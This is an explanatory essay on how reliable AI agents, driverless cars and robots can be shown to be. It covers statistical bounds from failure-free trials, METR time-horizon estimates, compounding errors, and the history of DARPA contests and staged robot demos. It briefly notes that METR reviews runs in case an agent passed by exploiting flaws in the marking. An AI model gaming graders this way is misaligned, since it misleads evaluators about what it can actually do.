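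Suppose a system has run *n* times without failing. Assume that every run has the same chance of failure, *p*, and that the runs don't affect each other. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see how bad the system could still be, find the value of *p* that would make such a record a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

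*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. Engineers count reliability in nines (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three), and each extra nine takes ten times as many clean runs to demonstrate. The approximation is poor for very short records, but the exact equation still works. It gives an upper bound of 26% after ten clean runs and 95% after one.

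The bound is a worst case, and the system may be far more reliable. It also holds only for the conditions of the trials, so runs without failure in sunshine put no limit on the failure rate in snow. The rule doesn't apply if a company ran fifty trials and published only the ten that worked. Strictly speaking, a software update creates a new system with no track record.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven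 about 1.3 million miles in six years.

Even safe cars would probably fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive if some deaths are expected. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars.

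Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that, as a result, it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse. Waymo has since driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, which is enough to compare injury rates but far too little to estimate a death rate precisely.

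### Why testing runs out

Aircraft software has to be much more reliable than a car. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this limit runs for ten billion hours, on average, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

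Testers can also fix each fault as it appears, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. After the first repair, one of the experiment's programs failed on 98% of inputs. After the second it failed on 11%, and after the sixth on 0.08%. A line fitted to the figures implies that each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. On that trend, the program would reach the flight standard after 23 repairs. But faults that rarely cause failures take longer to find, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

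Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that separate teams may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and that ruling this out would again take an impossible amount of testing. Their objection applies at least as well to a panel of AI models trained on much the same text.

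Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". These arguments concern extreme targets, though. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, while agreeing that this won't be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception, in which a system handles one input a day but testers can run ten a second, so about 16 months of testing would reach even the flight standard. Testers can likewise run many AI agents' tasks much faster than users would, but they must still know what inputs the users will send.

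### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a popular explanation of why a good demonstration takes so long to become a good product. After a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, he thought the technology was very close. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he described what followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, he said, and every further nine takes "the same amount of work".

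If each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes the same amount of work, progress will look slower to the public the longer it goes on. Raising the share of trips completed without failure from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures in every hundred trips, which passengers would notice. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents only nine in every ten thousand.

Karpathy's evidence is personal experience. He put Tesla's progress over his five years there at "maybe three nines or two nines. I don't know". He gave no failure rates or measure of work, so the claim is hard to check even for Tesla.

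Butler and Finelli's data offer some support for Karpathy's claim. If each repair removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, then each nine takes the same number of repairs, about 1.6 for the program described above. But the fit is rough, since that program's last three repairs gained only about half a nine in total. The other programs in the experiment needed anywhere from less than one repair per nine to more than four. The time spent looking for faults is a larger problem for the claim, because it grows about tenfold with each nine. A company can offset this by putting ten times as many cars on the road or by simulating rare events, but then it does more work for each nine.

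The march of nines is a good reason not to judge a product by its demonstration, but a forecaster can use it to predict a date only by also knowing how many nines the job requires and how long each will take. Experience with self-driving cars may not answer those questions for other kinds of AI. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, suggested that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. Karpathy doubted that they have these abilities reliably enough. He accepted that software is far easier to change and spread than cars, but said that production software also needs many nines, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

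### How small errors add up

An agent that carries out a long task has to get many steps right. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, the agent finishes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It needs a success rate of 99.3% on each step to finish half the time, and 99.99% to finish 99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, which is often too pessimistic. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the task succeeds 90% of the time. A forecaster who wants to know whether agents can handle long projects should therefore look at both how many errors they make and how well they catch them.

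The calculation also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next sum. Qwen3-8B tried 100 such chains eight times each. When the task was 24 steps long, it got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same drop on longer chains. Further experiments traced much of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a fresh task, with the correct starting value, its error rate fell back to the short-task level.

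These were small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other agents. But using the success rate on short tasks to calculate the rate on long ones by multiplication may overestimate reliability because of this effect, or underestimate it if the agent can correct its own mistakes.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turned the idea of compounding errors into a model of AI agents. It draws on data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and reports their time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive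 element, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If *T* is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so running an agent with a one-day horizon twice doesn't give it a two-day horizon. In this model, the horizon for any success rate *p* is *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5, where *T* is the half-life, or 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

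METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine of reliability takes about two more years. This resembles Karpathy's march of nines, except that each nine takes a constant amount of time rather than a constant amount of work. The two would be equivalent only if the effort going into AI had stayed the same, and it has grown enormously. The time per nine would fall to about 13 months if horizons doubled every four months.

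METR itself fits a different curve, a logistic one, which has a second adjustable number. If *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for a success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

In March 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Rounding the 80% horizon to one hour gives (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/12, so β is about 0.56. The 99% horizon is then 12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.56), or about 11 seconds. Ord's model, with the same 50% horizon, gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes.

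A third candidate is the Weibull curve, which statisticians often use for lifetimes. It allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted it to METR's data and found that it did about as well as the logistic curve, with each fitting better for seven of the language models. All three curves agree on the 50% horizon in this example, but they differ widely at high success rates:

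| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 11 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.2 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The constant-rate model fits this agent badly, because it makes the 80% horizon nearly four times too long. But the 99% horizon of 11 seconds is also unreliable. METR found that Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be very easy, and that these few failures flatten the whole logistic curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. Putting 9 and 2 hours into the formula gives a 99% horizon of nearly four minutes, about twenty times the original figure.

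Testing agents on more tasks would help, but it would take a great many. In January 2026 METR estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. So many are needed because, under the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect score on 300 tasks only just limits the failure rate to 1%. METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, with lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. The share of new tasks that are faulty would also have to be far below 1%. If marking errors made 2% of them impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to distinguish the logistic curve from the Weibull curve using failures on easy tasks.

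METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons at higher reliability should follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. That is a reasonable guess about how fast they grow, but it doesn't establish how long they are now. A forecaster needs both to estimate when agents will do a day's work with 99% reliability.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton's Weibull fits suggested that the failure rate falls during a task for every model, so an agent that survives the early part becomes less likely to fail later. The rate fell more steeply for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result, and so gave up the constant failure rate, and called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

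Zhao argues that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. Overall, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because the agent fails more of the hard tasks early and leaves a growing share of easy ones. Ord had noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

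Running the same task several times can help to separate the two explanations. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs suggested that, for several leading models, the failure rate rises during a task. But that interpretation assumes that the early steps of long tasks are as easy as those of short ones, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment found that they were not. It is therefore still unclear whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task, and so whether an agent that has worked well for an hour deserves more trust in the next.

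### When one success is enough

For some work, reliability hardly matters. If somebody can check the answers cheaply and throw away the bad ones, the useful measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. When each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An agent that solves a problem only once in a thousand tries will still solve it about ten times on average over 10,000 tries, and the chance that it never succeeds is about 1 in 22,000.

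Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language line by line. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that this can happen even without an outside force. Terence Tao described their proof, which also has a computer-checkable version, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

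The 10,000 agents may not have made 10,000 independent attempts, so the formula doesn't give their chance of success. But the same principle applies, because one correct proof was enough and any number of failed attempts used only time and computing. Buckmaster disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves for the method, but this doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

These proofs clearly show that AI can make mathematical discoveries, so they are enough to support a forecast that it will make more. They don't show how often the same systems would solve problems of similar difficulty, because that also depends on how many problems the systems tried and failed to solve. Someone forecasting that AI will prove any given theorem on request therefore needs to know about the failures too.

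The method also depends on the quality of the check. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand. It will accept about ten good answers and ten bad ones, so only about half of the accepted answers will be right. Formal proof checkers are far stricter, although a person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Software tests are usually much weaker, and there may be no easy way to check an essay or a business plan.

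More attempts don't help with a problem that the agent can never solve. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would solve 50% of the tasks in one attempt, but only about 67% at least once in eight attempts. An agent with an even chance on every task would also solve 50% in one attempt, but over 99% at least once in eight.

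### When every attempt counts

When every attempt has consequences, as when a self-driving car crosses a junction, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this is *p*ᵏ, the same calculation as for the steps of a long task. In the example above, GPT-5 would succeed in all eight attempts on about a third of the tasks, and the agent with even chances would do so on fewer than one in 200. The second agent's inconsistency is an advantage only when one good answer is enough.

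Requiring repeated success also shortens an agent's time horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the 50% horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when all four runs had to succeed.

The same agent can face both standards in one job. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk to approve can make mistakes as long as the clerk catches them, and the company can ask it to try again. If the company removes the clerk, any mistake in a draft becomes a mistake in a real payment. METR notes that checking takes human time, and that some hard-to-verify work isn't worth automating below a success rate of about 98%.

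Suppose such an agent makes 100 payments a day and gets 99.9% of them right. It has a 90% chance of getting through a day without a mistake, but only a 5% chance of getting through a month. To have a 95% chance of a month without a mistake, it could fail on at most one payment in about 58,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need to see about 175,000 payments in a row without a mistake before it could be confident that the agent was that reliable. At 100 payments a day, that would take nearly five years.

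## Public demonstrations and contests of cars and robots

Developers usually demonstrate a machine in public without waiting years for it to build a clean record. They usually choose the road or stage and leave outsiders to work out what the demonstration means. A genuine demonstration proves that the machine can do the task at least once. How much more it proves depends on how it was arranged, which is unusually well documented for driverless cars.

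### Motorway drives, 1987 to 1995

Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the University of the Armed Forces in Munich, began with a Mercedes van fitted with cameras and computers. In 1987 (the date given by InsideEVs), the van drove itself along a motorway that had not yet opened and so had no traffic. It covered 20 km at its top speed of 96 km/h, according to *For pioneering contributions to autonomic driving*, a prize citation from the Eduard Rhein Stiftung, a German foundation. By 1994, two Mercedes saloons with Dickmanns's system were driving at up to 130 km/h in ordinary traffic near Paris, with guests on board. They kept their distance from other cars without help and suggested lane changes, but a person had to confirm each one.

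Two much longer drives followed in 1995. In July, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan, a trip they called "No Hands Across America". A computer steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The researchers steered when low sun, shadows or fresh tarmac without lane markings kept the computer from steering reliably. They also worked the throttle and brake for the whole trip, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*.

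In November, Dickmanns's team drove from Munich to Denmark, and the car covered about 95% of the distance without intervention. That is a lower share than Carnegie Mellon's, but this computer controlled the speed as well as the steering. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, an account on a website about Dickmanns's work, has the details. The car drove itself for more than 1,600 km, and its longest unbroken stretch was about 160 km, so there must have been at least nine interruptions. The safety driver had to signal each of its more than 400 lane changes because no camera faced backwards. When the car reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch, the safety driver also had to watch for distant obstacles.

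These drives showed that a computer could follow a lane by sight for hours at a time. But Dickmanns's team mainly concluded that the next system should be able to detect its own errors. A car that steers correctly 98% of the time but can't detect when it is about to make an error needs a person to watch it constantly.

Pomerleau later recalled that the Carnegie Mellon team had estimated that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. The first driverless taxi service open to the general public began in 2020, 25 years after that estimate.

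### The DARPA car contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers in supply convoys, and it offered cash prizes in three contests.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Course | 142 miles of Mojave Desert | 132 miles of Nevada desert | About 55 miles of streets on a disused air base |
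| Best result | 7.5 miles | Finished, averaging 19 mph | Finished, averaging 14 mph |

DARPA (2014) recalled ten years later that it had announced the second race the day after the first ended. To prevent rehearsals, the agency closed the area to teams more than two months before the race and revealed the exact route two hours before the start, according to its *Report to Congress* (2006). Nobody could ride in a vehicle or steer it remotely, although a DARPA crew followed each one with a remote stop switch. Five vehicles finished, including a large truck that exceeded the ten-hour limit and remained in the desert overnight.

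A successful qualifying run can be weak evidence that a vehicle will finish the race. Mojavaton was the first vehicle to try the 2.5-mile qualifying course, and it completed it, but it covered only 23 of the 132 miles in the race.

DARPA was right to tell Congress that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. It also said that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge". Congress had already set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The armed forces fell far short of it.

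The 2007 contest added traffic. DARPA gave the finalists a map two days ahead and their list of checkpoints five minutes before the start. The robots shared the streets with each other and with 30 cars that had professional drivers and safety cages. Oren (2007), in *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, described the day from the trackside. Officials removed two robots for driving too slowly. A 12-ton truck sat still for twenty minutes, then jumped a kerb and headed for a building until somebody shut it down. The MIT and Cornell robots, which both went on to finish, bumped into each other. Several times, race control stopped every vehicle at once.

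The contest showed that a car could handle junctions, parking and moving traffic with nobody at the controls, but it was far too short to measure safety. By the 3/*n* rule, even a faultless 55-mile run is consistent with a failure rate as high as one every 18 miles. American drivers have about one reported crash every 500,000 miles.

Two months later General Motors, which had sponsored the winning team, said it expected to have driverless cars on the road around 2018. In CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?*, Sebastian Thrun, who co-led the Stanford team that came second, called the goal technically attainable but doubted that such cars would reach showrooms within a decade, because of regulation. No carmaker was selling a driverless car in 2018.

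### Google's 140,000 miles

Google hired Thrun and other veterans of the contests. In October 2010 it revealed that its cars had driven themselves for more than 140,000 miles on public roads in California. Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* (2010) and many others repeated the figure. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that the cars had driven over 1,000 miles with no human intervention, and the 140,000 miles "with only the slightest human help". Google did not say how often its drivers had taken over, so nobody outside the company could work out a failure rate.

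The 1,000 miles came from a challenge that Google's founders had set, to drive ten difficult routes of about 100 miles each. The team could retry each route until the car completed it without help, so the total includes only successful runs. Completing all ten routes was a real achievement, but a car with only a 50% chance of success on each attempt would do it in about 20 attempts on average.

The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reported that the cars also relied on maps Google had made by driving the same routes manually. Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, said in Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* (2011) that the car would probably be confused if the highway department shifted the lanes by half a width. Two people rode in each car in case it behaved strangely. John Leonard, who had led MIT's team in the 2007 contest, admired the performance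 but thought it very different from turning a robot loose with little prior information. He worried most about rare events, such as a box falling off the vehicle in front.

Forecasts based on these events were fairly cautious. The New York Times wrote that even the most optimistic predictions put deployment more than eight years away. Urmson called a decade "a safe estimate" but added that it was really hard to say. His estimate was about right for a limited taxi service.

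Google then removed the help in stages, as Steve Mahan's rides illustrate. Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in the driver's seat in 2012 with a test driver beside him and a police escort. In 2014 he rode in a closed car park. In 2015 he rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas, as Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes. The car drove itself on all three rides, but only the last showed that it could be left to do so in ordinary traffic. Even then, Google's fleet drove its next million miles with test drivers on board.

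### The 2015 robot contest

DARPA tried the same approach with robots after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, where radiation kept people out of the damaged buildings. In the final of its Robotics Challenge, in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and do a surprise task. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. Carnegie Mellon University, whose robot came third, gives their times as about 44, 50 and 55 minutes. Sofge (2015), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, guessed that a kindergartner could do the same in ten minutes.

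DARPA had also made the tasks easier. Sofge compares them with the 2012 plan, which required robots to climb a ladder, reconnect a hose and break through a concrete wall. By 2015, DARPA had replaced the ladder with four stairs, and the hose with a switch on one day and a plug held in place by magnets on the other. Robots had to make only a small hole in the wall. Of the original tasks, only opening the door was unchanged.

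The robots fell often. People could lift a fallen robot back onto its feet for a ten-minute penalty. Carnegie Mellon's was the only robot that got up by itself. Only one team tried every task on both days without a fall or a physical rescue.

People also did much of the work remotely, a fact that *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge* calls "lesser-known". Nine people controlled the fourth-placed robot, The Robot Report found, while the operators of the second- and third-placed robots took over when needed. DARPA limited remote control by degrading the communication link, and it required the robots to carry their own power, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015).

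Sofge called the contest a failure. That judgment is hard to dispute for the robots of 2015, because some of the best laboratories in the world had prepared for years and the results were public. The failure is much weaker evidence about later robots. Sofge reports that Boris Sofman, a roboticist who ran a company making toy cars, compared the contest to the desert race of 2004. No vehicle finished that race, but five finished the next year's race.

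### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube with its fingers. It also published a success rate, which few demonstrators do. The hand succeeded 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which need 26 turns, and 60% of the time on easier ones that need 15. These figures came from ten trials, so the true rate for the hardest scrambles could be from about 3% to 56%.

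The hand also relied on a conventional program to work out which faces of the cube to turn. Cameras tracked where the cube was in the hand, but sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When cameras had to measure that as well, the hand never completed the hard sequence. The demonstration was mainly a test of dexterity, and it showed that a neural network trained only in simulation could control a real hand. OpenAI nevertheless disbanded its robotics team within two years, and the hand did not lead to a product.

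### Humanoids with people at the controls

In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a human hand at the edge of the picture making the same movements, and Musk added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. That October, at a Tesla event near Los Angeles, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Remote operators controlled much of what the robots did, and one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it.

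1X was more open about using a human operator when it began taking orders for its household robot, NEO, in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal watched NEO take about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher while a 1X employee controlled it with a virtual-reality headset.

A demonstration with a remotely steered robot still tests the robot's hardware. If a person can fold a shirt through the robot's hands, then its motors, joints and cameras are good enough for folding shirts, and the remaining problem is mostly software. DARPA made a similar point about the 2005 race, in which every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing. But software was the harder part of driving, and a viewer who doesn't know about the operator will assume that the robot's software is controlling its movements.

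### Demonstrations of 2025 and 2026

Recent demonstrations are much stronger. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. That November the company ran an espresso-making robot for 13 hours. It also reported that a new training method had roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, a gain of about a third of a nine in reliability. In April 2026 another company, Generalist, reported an average success rate of 99% on a set of hand tasks where its earlier methods had reached 64%. The robots had been trained on these tasks, with about an hour of robot data for each.

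Beijing has held a half-marathon for humanoid robots since 2025. In the first race, 21 robots started and six finished. The winner took 2 hours 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes, and people ran alongside it. A year later, the winner navigated autonomously and took about 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance. A remotely controlled robot finished sooner but lost because the rules penalized remote control. The gain in speed and endurance is clear, but it has little bearing on housework, where the difficulty is handling objects.

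### What to ask about a demonstration

The number of attempts matters most when the demonstration is a video, because viewers can't tell from the finished film how many takes it needed. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes.

Who chose the task and the setting also matters. Developers naturally choose tasks their machine does well, and viewers tend to assume that it can do similar tasks equally well. A person who can drive across a desert can also drive in a town, but the robots that crossed the desert in 2005 had never dealt with a junction. Contest organizers choose more neutrally, though they also want a good show. DARPA's easier tasks in 2015 suggest that organizers will adjust the test to suit the entrants.

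People can help a machine by steering it, advising it, or standing by to take over. Standing by hides how serious the machine's failures are, because the person steps in before the consequences appear. When Pomerleau or Jochem took the wheel, the only trace was a slight drop in the percentage of the trip that the car steered itself, so nobody knows which of those moments would have ended in a crash.

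A machine may also have been prepared for the particular scene in a demonstration. Google's cars used maps that showed where to expect every traffic light, so the 140,000 miles were weak evidence about unmapped roads. Such preparation can be reasonable, since a factory robot will handle the same parts every day, but the result applies only to places where someone has done the same preparation.

Finally, the consequences of a failure show how confident the developers were. A spoiled espresso does almost no harm, and a fall in the 2015 contest lost a team ten minutes. A crash in Austin could have killed Mahan and perhaps ended the project. Google's willingness to take that risk was better evidence of reliability than the ride itself, because Google drew on test data that outsiders could not see.

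### Videos, contests and public trials

Viewers of a staged video usually have to trust the developer on all of these questions. In a contest, an outsider sets the task, every entrant gets the same number of attempts, and the failures are public. No car finished the 2004 contest, but if each of the 15 teams had instead released a film of its best seven miles, the field would have looked far more advanced than it was.

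Videos can still help predict performance. In 2005, DARPA asked every applicant for a five-minute film of its vehicle, and at least two staff members graded each one. The grades correlated significantly with performance in the race. DARPA could rank the vehicles because it had 136 films to compare, all made to the same brief by teams that expected an inspection. A single promotional video offers no such comparison, and ranking vehicles is easier than estimating how often any of them would fail.

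Trials open to the public are the most informative. Passengers choose their own destinations and travel times, and they post their own videos when something goes wrong, so the developer can no longer choose which trips the public hears about. There are also far more trips, so rare failures start to appear. The developer still decides where and in what weather the service runs, and may still have staff helping remotely.

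### The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations are an effective way to settle whether something is possible. After the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, nobody could seriously maintain that a computer was unable to drive across a desert, and one finisher would have been enough to show that it could. A sceptic who waits for a product before accepting that a capability exists will usually accept it years late.

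The car contests also led to working products, partly by training the people who built them and testing the parts they used. Urmson joined Google after working on the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007. A team called DAD, which dropped out of the 2005 contest after 26 miles, had built a spinning laser sensor that scanned in every direction. Its founder's company, Velodyne, sold an improved version to most of the teams that finished in 2007 and then to Google. Pomerleau and Jochem turned their steering program into a device that warns truck drivers when they drift out of their lane. This narrower product was ready much sooner than a driverless car because the driver was still there to deal with its mistakes.

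The pace of improvement in the contests was a poor guide to when driverless taxis would arrive, though. In 19 months the best vehicle went from covering 5% of a desert course to finishing one, and two years later cars were driving in traffic. Projecting that pace forward would have put driverless taxis at about 2010. The public service opened in 2020, 13 years after the last contest, and covered only some of the suburbs of Phoenix.

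## Benchmark tests of AI agents

A benchmark gives developers less control over what the public sees than a demonstration does. Every model attempts the same tasks and is graded by the same rule, and failures count toward the score. The score is a success rate on those tasks, and forecasters disagree about how much it shows about performance on ordinary work.

Much of the argument concerns a METR chart that plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the tests behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes that remark and criticizes what people infer from the chart.

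### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' relevant experience on average. These professionals work as fast as they can, generally from the same instructions as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

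An agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it run commands and use tools, then tries every task six times. METR adjusts that software beforehand on a small practice set. A program marks the results, and staff review suspicious runs in case the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Finally, METR fits its logistic curve to the results and reads off the 50% and 80% horizons. To find the margin of error, METR draws random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

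The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to mean how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault.

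### From one hour to 27 hours

When METR published its first time-horizon paper in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, found the same long-run rate. Growth has since been faster. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but this is only approximate because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

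The error ranges are wide. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the estimate was 12 hours and the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Ajeya Cotra, who drafted the biological anchors report and now works at METR, wrote that the ranges were wide because the benchmark was "nearly saturated" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Only 19 of its tasks took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once and four reliably.

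In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had then. The November update added much longer tasks, but the human times for these are mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is closer to the first forecast, but the newer tasks are harder, so the figure is not a fair test of either forecast.

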